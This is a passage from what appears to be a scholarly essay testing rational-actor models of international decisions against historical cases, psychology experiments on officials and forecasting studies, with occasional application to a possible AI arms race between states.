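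Only a few members of the ExComm knew about the offer. Robert Kennedy's memoir obscured it, and in 1989 Sorensen admitted he had edited the explicit deal out of the text. For more than twenty years, public accounts of the best-known example of successful nuclear pressure omitted one of its main facts. An analyst who inferred Kennedy's goals from the public settlement would have thought him much less willing to compromise than he was. It is less clear how much the offer influenced Khrushchev, because Soviet records suggest he had decided to withdraw before he heard about it.

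The ExComm also underestimated the forces an invasion would have met. The CIA estimated that about 10,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, but there were about 42,000. They had roughly 100 short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invading force, which American officials did not know when the military chiefs recommended an air strike followed by an invasion. On 27 October Moscow told its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission, but nobody knows whether his officers would have obeyed while under attack.

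Neither leader fully controlled his own forces. Also on 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without asking Moscow. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and both countries sent up fighters. According to Allison's book, Kennedy responded, "There is always some son-of-a-bitch who doesn't get the word." In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the submarine's captain considered firing the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it.

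The new evidence strengthens the rational-actor account of Kennedy, who weighed the risks and arranged a compromise that most of his advisers opposed. When the U-2 was shot down over Cuba, he refused to order the retaliation that the ExComm had agreed on in advance. But an account of two careful leaders would not have predicted the incidents of 27 October, any of which could have started the war both were trying to avoid.

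### Criticisms of Allison

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that Allison's *Essence of Decision* never gave the rational-actor model a fair test, though many readers conclude from the book that the model failed to explain the Cuban missile crisis. They argue that Allison's version of the model was too simple to succeed. He looked for the one goal that best explained the Soviet deployment and settled on the strategic balance. But a rational government can have several goals, and Khrushchev may also have wanted to protect Cuba and embarrass the United States. Allison's model also ignored uncertainty and, more surprisingly, said almost nothing about how each side should allow for the other's response.

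Bendor and Hammond use a small game to show what this leaves out. The United States can watch Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can send missiles or not. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Soviet Union sends missiles | Soviet Union holds back |
|---|---|---|
| United States watches closely | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| United States watches casually | −1, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the United States watches closely, the Soviet Union does better to hold back. But if the Soviet Union holds back, the United States does better to save the effort and watch casually. The Soviet Union then does better to send missiles, which gives the United States reason to watch closely again. No pair of fixed choices is therefore a Nash equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, neither side can predict the other's choice, and the United States watches closely one time in three while the Soviet Union sends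 missiles six times in ten. Even an analyst who knew both governments' goals exactly could give only the probability of each choice.

In September 1962, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because the risk was greater than any it had taken before. The analysts assumed that the Soviet government was cautious and rational. Reasoning about what a sensible rival would do clearly gave the wrong answer in this case, though that does not prove that Khrushchev was irrational.

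The organisational model has a different weakness. Allison thought that organisations following simple rules would behave simply and predictably, but they may not. A government that begins by cooperating and then copies its rival's last move will show lasting restraint towards one rival and retaliate repeatedly against another. Organisations can also be more capable than their members. To develop its Polaris missile, the US Navy had several teams work separately on the same key component. If each of four teams has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. Routines caused trouble in October 1962, but without them the United States could not have found the Soviet missiles in Cuba or run a blockade at a few days' notice.

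The bargaining model fits the ExComm least well. Presidents appoint their senior officials and can dismiss them, so they do not always need to bargain with them. Officials who want the same thing may also argue about what will work. Allison's best-known proposition was that officials' opinions depend on which department they represent, but the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, was at first one of the more cautious advisers while his generals wanted to attack. In Allison's own account, Bendor and Hammond found little sign of the coalitions, vote-trading and press leaks that usually go with political bargaining. The blockade seems to have been the option Kennedy and his closest advisers preferred. Bendor and Hammond also complain that the model contains so many influences, down to the participants' personalities and metabolisms, that almost no outcome could count against it. Critics more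 often accuse rational-actor models of this kind of circularity.

Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow rewrote the book in 1999 to take account of the tapes. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that the new edition still does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the old conceptual problems unsolved.

### July 1914

European leaders in July 1914 either lacked the time to pull back that Kennedy and Khrushchev had in 1962, or did not use it. After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June, German leaders promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia mobilised its army, and by 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

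One explanation is that German leaders took a calculated risk because they expected Germany's position to weaken. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border, and German generals thought that by about 1917 they would no longer be able to win a two-front war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped that Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia quickly while the other powers stood aside, but he accepted the danger of a general war. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with Russia as the rising state.

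The argument depends on how likely leaders thought war was if they waited. Suppose that German leaders valued victory at 100, defeat at 0 and lasting peace at 70, and put their chance of victory at 60 per cent in 1914 and 30 per cent in 1917. Fighting in 1914 was then worth 60. If they put the chance of lasting peace at r, waiting was worth 70r + 30(1 − r), so they would wait only if r was above three quarters. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders also wanted war in order to expand, which would lower the value they placed on peace and make waiting even less attractive.

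Military plans offer another explanation. Germany planned to attack through Belgium and defeat France before the slower Russian army was ready, so each day of Russian mobilisation made delay more dangerous. On 1 August the Kaiser, who wrongly believed that Britain would keep France neutral, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east instead. Moltke said this was impossible, and the year before, the army had stopped preparing its plan for an eastern campaign. In Russia, generals persuaded the tsar that mobilising only part of the army would wreck any later attempt to mobilise all of it.

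The political scientists Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera added that European generals wrongly expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, although recent wars had shown how well soldiers with machine guns and trenches could defend themselves. If the generals had recognised the strength of defence, a few days' head start would have mattered much less, and Germany would have had less reason to fear Russia's growth.

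Germany made its promise to Austria-Hungary more than three weeks before Russia mobilised, so timetables cannot explain it, and a calculated risk is a better explanation. But at the end of July, when Bethmann Hollweg belatedly urged Austria-Hungary to accept mediation, the military plans left him almost no time. Running the risk may therefore have been rational given what German leaders believed, even though their beliefs about attack and defence were poor and they had not understood how little control they would have later.

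### The 1983 war scare

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised the steps leading to nuclear war. Many writers believe that Soviet leaders thought it might be cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. The Nation's *Standing on the Brink*, a review of a book by the historian Taylor Downing, describes the danger as the highest since the Cuban missile crisis and says the Reagan administration was unaware of it. Miles (2020) disputes this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using political, military and intelligence archives from the former Eastern bloc. According to Miles, Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence effort that supposedly set off the alarm, was nowhere near operational at the time, and Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. If Miles is right, the Soviets interpreted a frightening signal correctly, and the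 episode does not belong on lists of near-disasters caused by misperception. But the observers' calm is weaker evidence of what the few men at the top in Moscow privately feared.

### Are most states rational?

Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) argue in *How States Think* that most states are rational most of the time, without claiming that leaders maximise expected utility. They call a state rational if its leaders act on credible theories of how the world works and reach their decisions through real deliberation.

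A credible theory has realistic assumptions, consistent logic and evidence in its favour. Several theories qualify, including realist ones, in which states compete for power to survive, and liberal ones, in which trade, democracy or international institutions can reduce conflict. *What Makes a State Rational?* (Gluck, 2023) describes three forms of deliberation: policymakers may agree from the start, come to agree through debate, or fail to agree and leave a leader to decide. For the decision to be rational, the debate must be open, without coercion, lying or suppression of information. Rational leaders must also put their state's survival first. Rationality does not depend on the outcome, so a rational decision can end in disaster.

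Mearsheimer and Rosato reject expected utility as a standard because they think leaders cannot know the probabilities of events in international politics and instead use theories to decide what matters and what is likely to follow. Gluck doubts that this differs much from expected utility, since predicting a policy's effects also means judging which are more likely. International politics is uncertain but not random. For example, an American government is right to spend more on preventing terrorism than on preparing for a British invasion of Massachusetts.

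The book's evidence consists mainly of ten decisions that other scholars have often called irrational, including Germany's behaviour in July 1914, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the enlargement of NATO after the Cold War. Mearsheimer and Rosato find that leaders relied on credible theories and deliberated in all ten cases. They also describe four decisions that were not rational, among them Britain's neglect of its army in the 1930s and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In their account, the case for invading Iraq relied on two theories that had already failed, one that the United States could impose democracy by force and the other that democracy would then spread from Iraq to its neighbours. They add that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld prevented a serious discussion of what would happen after Baghdad fell.

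The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo disputed this classification in *Thinking Like a State*, an exchange with Mearsheimer and Rosato (Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo, 2023). They disagree most sharply over Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Mearsheimer and Rosato's book calls rational. Days before the invasion, Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council at which every member supported him. Yarhi-Milo considers this a performance, and contrasts it with the Bush administration, whose officials argued openly about the size of the force for Iraq. Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that Putin did not dismiss a single minister or top general before the war, and that the Russian elite had long opposed Ukrainian membership of NATO. But the lack of dismissals is poor evidence of free debate, because officials who were too afraid to object would have given Putin no reason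 to dismiss them.

Yarhi-Milo's larger objection is that the standard is hard to falsify, since an outsider can rarely tell real deliberation from a ritual held after the leader has decided. Deliberation may also strengthen a shared bias rather than remove it. Gluck finds the case studies too brief to settle such questions. On the American escalation in Vietnam, for example, the book reports that President Johnson met his advisers but gives almost no detail of what they said. Kertzer similarly argues in *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) that the same book draws conclusions its evidence cannot support, and that it treats psychologists who revise particular assumptions of rational models as if they rejected rationality altogether.

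Mearsheimer and Rosato chose their ten cases because they looked difficult for their argument. That is a reasonable way to test whether a famous blunder was really irrational, but a poor way to estimate how often states are rational, because fourteen well-known decisions are not a representative sample of foreign policy.

Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato's conclusion is correct, it gives little support to game-theoretic models of arms races, which assume that leaders compare payoffs and probabilities. It also predicts much less than those models do. After free debate, one government might adopt a realist theory in which rivals exploit any restraint, while another might adopt a liberal theory in which inspections can make restraint safe. Both would be rational by this definition, but they would make opposite decisions about a treaty. Mearsheimer and Rosato expect the United States and China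 to behave rationally and still compete for security.

### From crises to long races

Kennedy spent most of thirteen days on Cuba. No president gives that much attention to a ten-year weapons programme, so a single-chooser model probably suits races less well than crises. Bendor and Hammond cite a study by Wilfrid Kohl that compared several models of how presidents and their subordinates make policy. It found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. Allison tested his bargaining model on a crisis, the kind of decision where it should be weakest. The model better explains decisions such as the number of Minuteman missiles or the American position on missile defences.

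The rational-actor model fits long races better than crises in one respect, because governments have time to collect evidence and correct mistakes. Kennedy had to decide whether to invade Cuba without knowing that there were short-range nuclear weapons on the island, whereas the United States learned within a few years that the Soviet Union was not ahead in the missile gap. But the American missile build-up continued anyway, so extra time helps only if somebody with authority is willing to reconsider.

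Decisions made slowly, before a crisis, also limit what leaders can do during it. German staff officers had decided on the invasion of Belgium years before 1914. The Eisenhower administration had offered missiles to Turkey in the 1950s, mainly to reassure NATO allies, and Kennedy inherited the commitment and the problem of how to end it. In an AI race, companies and ministries would likewise make most choices about what to build and how to control it long before any emergency reached a head of government.

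A crisis can in turn restrain the race in some ways and intensify it in others. Within a year of the missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and signed the partial ban on nuclear tests. But soon after the crisis a senior Soviet diplomat warned an American official that his country would never again let itself be treated this way, and the Soviet Union went on to build an intercontinental missile force larger than the American one.

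## Experiments on officials and the public

Archives record each decision only once, so historians cannot tell whether a leader would have made another choice if an adviser had worded the same options differently. In an experiment, researchers give many people the same choice, randomly vary one feature, such as the wording, and compare the answers. Most of these experiments test whether people have consistent goals and whether their beliefs follow the evidence.

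### Prospect theory

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which holds that people judge gains and losses from a reference point. This may be their present position or one they think they deserve. A loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Each extra unit of gain or loss also matters less than the one before, so people tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble, but will gamble to escape a certain loss.

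In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated how a typical person values a change of size x:

gain: x^0.88

loss: −2.25 × x^0.88

Suppose a leader can either sign an agreement that guarantees the country a six-month lead in AI or keep racing, with an even chance of a 12-month lead or no lead. A leader who compares these outcomes with having no lead sees gains, while one who compares them with the 12-month lead the country held last year sees losses.

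| Reference point | Value of the agreement | Value of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival | 4.8 | 0.5 × 8.9 = 4.5 | Agreement |
| Last year's 12-month lead | −10.9 | 0.5 × −20.0 = −10.0 | Race |

A leader who maximises expected utility might choose either option, depending on how much they value a longer lead. But they would make the same choice in both rows, because the possible outcomes are the same.

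Prospect theory therefore predicts that a leader who feels behind will take risks to catch up. Both sides can feel behind at once, if the leading country remembers a larger lead and the trailing country compares itself with its rival. Loss aversion also makes bargaining harder. With the values above, a government that gave up six months of progress would feel worse off unless its rival's concession was worth about 15 months to it. Kahneman and Renshon argue in *Hawkish Biases* that loss aversion is one of several biases that favour hawks.

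Prospect theory doesn't always predict more racing, because people also give too much weight to small probabilities. By the 1992 estimates, they treat a 5 per cent chance of a loss as if it were about 11 per cent. A leader who sees a small chance of losing control of an AI system may therefore be more cautious than one who maximises expected utility. The theory can also become as circular as a rational-actor model if the analyst chooses the reference point after seeing the decision.

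### Testing legislators

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The first was a version of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known question, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the same programmes by how many people will die.

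The first task had 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. The others in the table had about 380 politicians and 4,400 citizens. The percentages come from the study's *Supporting Materials*.

| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble, when the question described gains | 41% | 36% |
| The gamble, when the question described losses | 80% | 71% |
| Extending a programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
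| The economic plan described as current policy | 67% | 64% |

The wording of the disease question shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35. A defender of rational choice could reply that some people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, so the two versions don't describe quite the same outcomes. Even so, politicians were clearly no less sensitive to the wording than citizens were.

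The third row may show that politicians trust officials' forecasts more than citizens do, although it looks like a sunk-cost error, in which people keep spending because they have already spent so much. In the scenario, a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and was still $50 million or $200 million short of recovering it. Officials asked for another $100 million and forecast that this would recover both the new money and the whole shortfall. Anyone who believed the forecast had a good reason to agree, since $100 million would bring back $150 million or $300 million. The larger shortfall also did not make politicians more willing to continue, as 81 per cent agreed when it was $200 million and 86 per cent when it was $50 million.

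The gap in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. Sheffer and his co-authors also asked how much a community centre's budget would have to grow to justify waiting two years instead of building it in six months for $10 million. The average answer was $14.3 million among politicians and $14.6 million among citizens. In the disease, loan and economic-plan tasks, some politicians read versions that made them feel more accountable for their choice, such as a loan task in which an election was a month away and reporters wanted an answer. These versions made no significant difference overall in any of the three tasks.

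### Does experience help?

In 2014 Brad LeVeck, Emilie Hafner-Burton, David Victor, James Fowler and a colleague published an experiment on 102 policy and business elites, who averaged 21 years of experience in diplomacy or policymaking. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Someone who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but the elites were more likely than students and the general public to reject low ones. The more experienced elites tended to demand even more.

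Rejecting a low offer can be rational for someone who values fairness or a reputation for toughness, but a model that counts only material gains would wrongly predict acceptance. Leaders could likewise reject an AI agreement that left both countries better off than racing if they thought their own country's share was insulting. Negotiators do sometimes accept unequal terms, as Japan did in the Washington Naval Treaty.

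Hafner-Burton, LeVeck, Victor and Fowler also studied attitudes to trade treaties among 92 American policy elites and 509 students. They measured people's patience and their skill at strategic reasoning, meaning the ability to anticipate how others will respond over several moves of a game. Patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many members and larger long-term benefits. Enforcement provisions made people more willing to ratify a treaty, but skill at strategic reasoning had about twice the effect.

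The rational-actor model may therefore describe some officials better than others. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Mark Paradis reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from a laboratory bargaining game and a study of German foreign policy in the 1920s. Among people who cared only about their own gains, those more motivated to understand the situation adapted better to the balance of power.

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that experience has both good and bad psychological effects, and that the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions in war. An experienced president can better check what advisers are doing, and an inexperienced one cannot make up for this just by appointing experienced advisers.

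In 2022, Kertzer pooled 162 comparisons from experiments run on both elites and ordinary people. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of them, or 12 per cent. In a separate analysis of foreign policy surveys, he found that many differences in opinion between elites and the public reflected elites' characteristics, such as age and sex, rather than their expertise.

This is weaker evidence of similarity than it first appears. If 50 officials are split evenly between two wordings and about half of them choose each option, the margin of error on the effect is about 28 percentage points. An experiment that small could detect only very large differences. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, also found that most of the treatments had no clear effect on anybody. Two groups that don't respond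 to a treatment will look alike.

| Comparisons included | Elites and public differed significantly |
|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's comparisons | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| After dropping unsuitable ones and merging similar ones | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Only those in which the treatment affected the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Only those in which the treatment affected elites | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The last row probably exaggerates the difference, because in a small sample an effect has to be unusually large to be statistically significant. Guntermann and Lenz did confirm that elites and the public make similar choices without any treatment (a correlation of 0.87). These experiments give little reason to expect experience to remove bias, but they do not show that a president would respond as a voter does.

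### Groups and advisers

Leaders usually consult other people, and a common defence of rational-actor models is that discussion cancels individual errors. This works when the errors are independent. Suppose five advisers each estimate a rival's progress with a typical random error of six months. The average of their estimates has a typical random error of only 2.7 months. But if all five also overestimate the rival's progress by four months because they share an assumption, averaging does not reduce that error.

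Voting can make a shared bias worse. In the disease question, 41 per cent of politicians gambled in the gain version and 80 per cent in the loss version. If five such politicians decided separately and then took a majority vote, the group would gamble 33 per cent of the time in the gain version and 94 per cent in the loss version.

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on real groups to study three biases: taking risks to avoid losses, valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it, and assuming that an adversary's harmful act was deliberate. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether a leader decided after hearing advice or the members decided as equals. Diverse groups did no better than like-minded ones and were slightly more likely to disagree.

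In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied these results to Ukraine. If Putin wanted to take greater risks because the invasion had gone badly, group discussion would probably not restrain him. These results also support Yarhi-Milo's doubt that deliberation removes shared biases.

In a later experiment, Kertzer and three colleagues (2025) examined how groups judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. Groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less in response to new information. This resembles the missile gap, when American estimates fell more slowly than the evidence justified.

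Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer found in four studies, including one that put people under time pressure, that people favour retaliation and standing firm when they rely on quick intuition, and diplomacy when they think analytically. Deterrence may therefore appeal to leaders partly because it feels right, although game theorists usually present it as the product of calculation.

Kertzer and another group of colleagues (2024) used American records of 2,685 foreign policy discussions between 1947 and 1988 to estimate how hawkish each participant was. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own views. The study was observational, and presidents may invite hawks when they are already considering force. But it covers real decisions, and it suggests that a forecaster should know who is advising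 the leader.

### Commitment, trust and signals in the laboratory

Some experimenters have turned the models into games. In 2015, Kai Quek, whose work is summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, tested Fearon's two main explanations for war. Conflict became much more common when one player was about to grow stronger and could not promise to refrain from using that strength. When power was shifting in this way, adding private information made no significant difference. In another of Quek's experiments, two players who could each use a "nuclear option" mostly did not use it, even though striking first gave an advantage. Players used it far more often when there were more than two of them.

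These results suggest that the commitment problem can cause conflict among real people as well as in formal models. Trust is harder to model. Yoder and Haynes ran a laboratory version of Kydd's model, in which a costly gesture can reveal peaceful intentions. Players cooperated less than the model predicted, and their behaviour depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start.

People who receive a signal may also miss what the sender meant by it. In a 2016 experiment by Quek, players with high resolve were more likely to give up something to show it, but their opponents did not back down as the senders expected. In a survey of members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, costly signals did change the members' assessments of a rival's resolve. The size of the change depended on their general views of foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. Both findings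 can be true, because someone can believe that a rival is resolute and still refuse to back down.

Quek later studied a cheaper kind of signal, in which the sender pays a cost at once but can recover part of it, depending on what it does next. These signals improved credibility even when the cost was low. This is encouraging for proposals like the deposit that Patell and Guest discuss, though a player in an experiment has far less to gain by deceiving an opponent than a government with a decisive lead in AI does.

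### Seeing the other side's point of view

Jervis argued that the security dilemma gets worse when people cannot see that their own side's defensive acts look threatening to the other side. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested for this failure in parallel experiments on the public in China and the United States. They found it in both countries, and more strongly among Chinese respondents.

Asking people to imagine the other side's position, one possible remedy, often led them to favour escalation rather than cooperation in experiments by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek. According to Quek's summary, it can backfire when people think the rival threatens their identity or goals. The idea has influenced the foreign policy doctrines of two Democratic administrations in the United States, according to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*.

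This may be because people imagine different rivals. Someone who already thinks the rival is frightened will see a case for reassurance, while someone who thinks it is ambitious will conclude that it plans to exploit any restraint. In three further studies, Kertzer and Renshon found that taking another's perspective made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish. Abbe (2026), a monograph for American officials, also warns of the risks of perspective-taking, and urges officials to learn how people in China tend to reason instead of assuming that Chinese people think like Americans.

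Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider nuclear weapons, economic ties, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the fact that each side's fears increase the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat, which suggests that governments cannot rely on explanation alone. Jervis's claim that defensive weapons ease the dilemma could still hold, because prompting someone to think about a distinction is much weaker than changing what a rival builds.

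These studies were about general rivalry and military threats, not AI. The blind spot could be larger for AI, because a company can describe a system as a product, a scientific advance or a defence against foreign attack. None of these descriptions would reassure a rival who sees only the system's military uses.

### Who can sell restraint at home?

President Nixon, a well-known anti-communist, opened relations with communist China in 1972, and people have said ever since that only a hawk could have done it. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea in survey experiments published in 2019, in which Americans judged hawkish and dovish presidents who tried to improve relations with an adversary. People had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and came to see the hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage whether the effort succeeded or failed.

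Voters who respond in this way may be reasoning well. Suppose they think a treaty is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, that a dove would sign 95 per cent of safe treaties and 60 per cent of unsafe ones, and that a hawk would sign 70 per cent of safe ones and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. The chance that the treaty is safe then rises to 61 per cent if a dove signs it and to 88 per cent if a hawk does.

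This also explains why Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, in the arms control study mentioned earlier, expect doves to need endorsements from well-informed legislators, which provide reassurance that a dove's own signature cannot. Hawks can win support for a treaty more easily, but they are less likely to want one, so a hawkish government is not necessarily more likely to produce one.

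Chinese leaders may also have to justify restraint to their public. Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked people in China in 2015 how they would react if their leader made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval was higher if the leader cited China's peaceful identity, the harm conflict would do to its development or United Nations mediation. It fell, especially among nationalists, if the leader backed down after American military threats. If public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, they can make the same concession more easily when Washington has not publicly demanded it under threat.

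During the trade war between China and the United States, Quek and John Koo found that Chinese leaders could reduce the political damage from a compromise by presenting it as a win. The United States could undermine this effort by presenting its own actions as a win, even if it was the one backing down.

Leaders can also misjudge what their supporters would accept. Kertzer and four colleagues (2026) compared surveys conducted between 2004 and 2024 of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. Elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was, and underestimated how far support from international organisations would sway it. In Putnam's terms, a president could think the win-set is smaller than it is and never propose an agreement that voters would have supported.

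### From one person's answer to a state's policy

In most of these experiments, nobody's career or country is at risk. Kertzer and colleagues found no evidence that telling people a scenario was hypothetical affected the results, but their test did not give anyone real responsibility for a war or a treaty. They also found that adding detail to a scenario weakened the treatment effects. Leaders receive far more detail than survey respondents do, so a single change of wording may influence them less.

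Politicians who agree to take part may also be unusual. Conservatives held 54 per cent of the seats in Canada's House of Commons but made up only 33 per cent of the Canadian politicians in Sheffer and colleagues' first round of interviews and 22 per cent in the second, according to their *Supporting Materials*. Most of the elites in these experiments have never decided whether to build a major weapon, and no experimenter has a sample of presidents or members of China's Politburo Standing Committee.

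Even a large effect gives limited help in predicting one person's choice. In the disease question, someone who always predicted that a politician would gamble would be right about 60 per cent of the time. Knowing the wording, and predicting caution for gains and a gamble for losses, would raise that to about 70 per cent. A forecaster would lack that knowledge in a real race, where no experimenter sets the wording and officials compete to persuade the leader that the country is ahead or behind.

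## Forecasting tests and war games

Someone who explains a past decision can choose goals and payoffs to fit the known outcome, but a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome can't. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, looked for studies that had compared game theorists' forecasts of real conflicts with those from other methods. Finding none, Green ran such a test in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002).

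### Green's tests

Green used real conflicts that had ended. He changed the names and other details in most of them, and gave forecasters a short description of the situation and the people involved. The forecasters chose the decision they thought most likely from a list, and Green counted a forecast as correct if it matched what had happened. He excluded answers from people who identified the conflict.

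To recruit game theorists, Green wrote to 558 people, most of them members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 sent forecasts. Most of those who gave a reason for refusing said they were too busy, but six thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to these problems. A group of mainly university students forecast the same decisions using their own judgement. Other students role-played the conflicts. Each played one person in the dispute and negotiated with the others, typically for up to an hour, and Green treated the group's decision as its forecast.

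Across six conflicts, the game theorists' forecasts were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for people using their own judgement and 64 per cent for the role-players. The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came from a single case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a controversial drug. They were right 84 per cent of the time in this case, but the drug's users took no part in the decision, so the board did not have to anticipate an opponent's moves. When Armstrong (2002) removed the case in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, the game theorists' accuracy fell to 28 per cent, the same as chance.

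Critics suggested that Green had chosen conflicts that did not suit game theory. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for these and the five earlier conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing students |
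|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree over investing in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
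| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages give each conflict equal weight and cover 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists, 354 by students using their own judgement, and 105 role-plays. The role-players did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. The role-players' most common answer was right in seven conflicts, and the game theorists' in three. Experience did not help the game theorists, as those with less than five years in the field were right 38 per cent of the time and the rest 29 per cent.

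Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be. The median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-playing, which differed from the actual results.

### What the tests do and do not measure

Green tested forecasts by game theorists rather than game theory itself, and he had no evidence that any of them built a formal model. In the first study, they were unpaid and spent less than 40 minutes on each conflict. Green replied that they would presumably have built models if they had thought it would help, and that those who spent longer were no more accurate. But nobody in the study spent the weeks that a serious model might take. Some game theorists also reject the test. Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what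 game theory is good at", and Robert Wilson of Stanford has said that the theory identifies what to take into account but doesn't give answers to specific situations. If they are right, Green's results are only weak evidence against game theory, but the theory also can't forecast whether two particular governments will sign a treaty.

Green's results are stronger evidence against analysts' ability to deduce a decision from a written description than against the rationality of the people who make it. The game theorists had to imagine the whole exchange, while the role-players had to make real offers and respond to real refusals. A student playing a union negotiator may calculate just as carefully as a game theorist would expect, so the results do not show that the people in these disputes were irrational.

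Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges, and none of them involved great powers or a new weapon. Seven were disputes over matters such as pay, investment and public subsidies. The only one between states was in 1975, when Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam and cut the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries moved troops to the border. Forecasters had to say whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam or Syria would release more water, and six of the eight game theorists correctly predicted that Syria would release more water. Nine of the ten role-plays also ended that way, but with so few forecasts the difference could easily be chance.

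The fixed list of answers also made the task easier than real forecasting. Green or others wrote most of the lists after the conflicts ended, so those lists were bound to include the true outcome. In October 1962, a forecaster might have listed an air strike, an invasion, a blockade and a protest, but left out the secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Armstrong was not a neutral judge. Several of the conflicts and many of the role-plays came from his earlier work. He also told Green in advance, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the first paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns. However, he had asked game theorists to propose conflicts that would suit them better, and none replied.

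Forecasters can also draw on past cases. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to think of similar conflicts and report how they had ended, and an administrator then derived a forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for experts using their own judgement. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Nobody has direct experience of a treaty to limit advanced AI, and a forecast about one would depend heavily on the analogy chosen. The Washington Naval Treaty would suggest that rivals may comply for years, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention would suggest that one of them may cheat in secret.

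### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model

The reported forecasting record of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita is far better than that of Green's game theorists. Since the early 1980s he has used a computer model to forecast political decisions for the American government, for companies and in academic journals. The model needs three numbers for each party to a decision: its position on a scale, its influence, and how much it cares about the issue. Experts on the country or subject usually supply these numbers.

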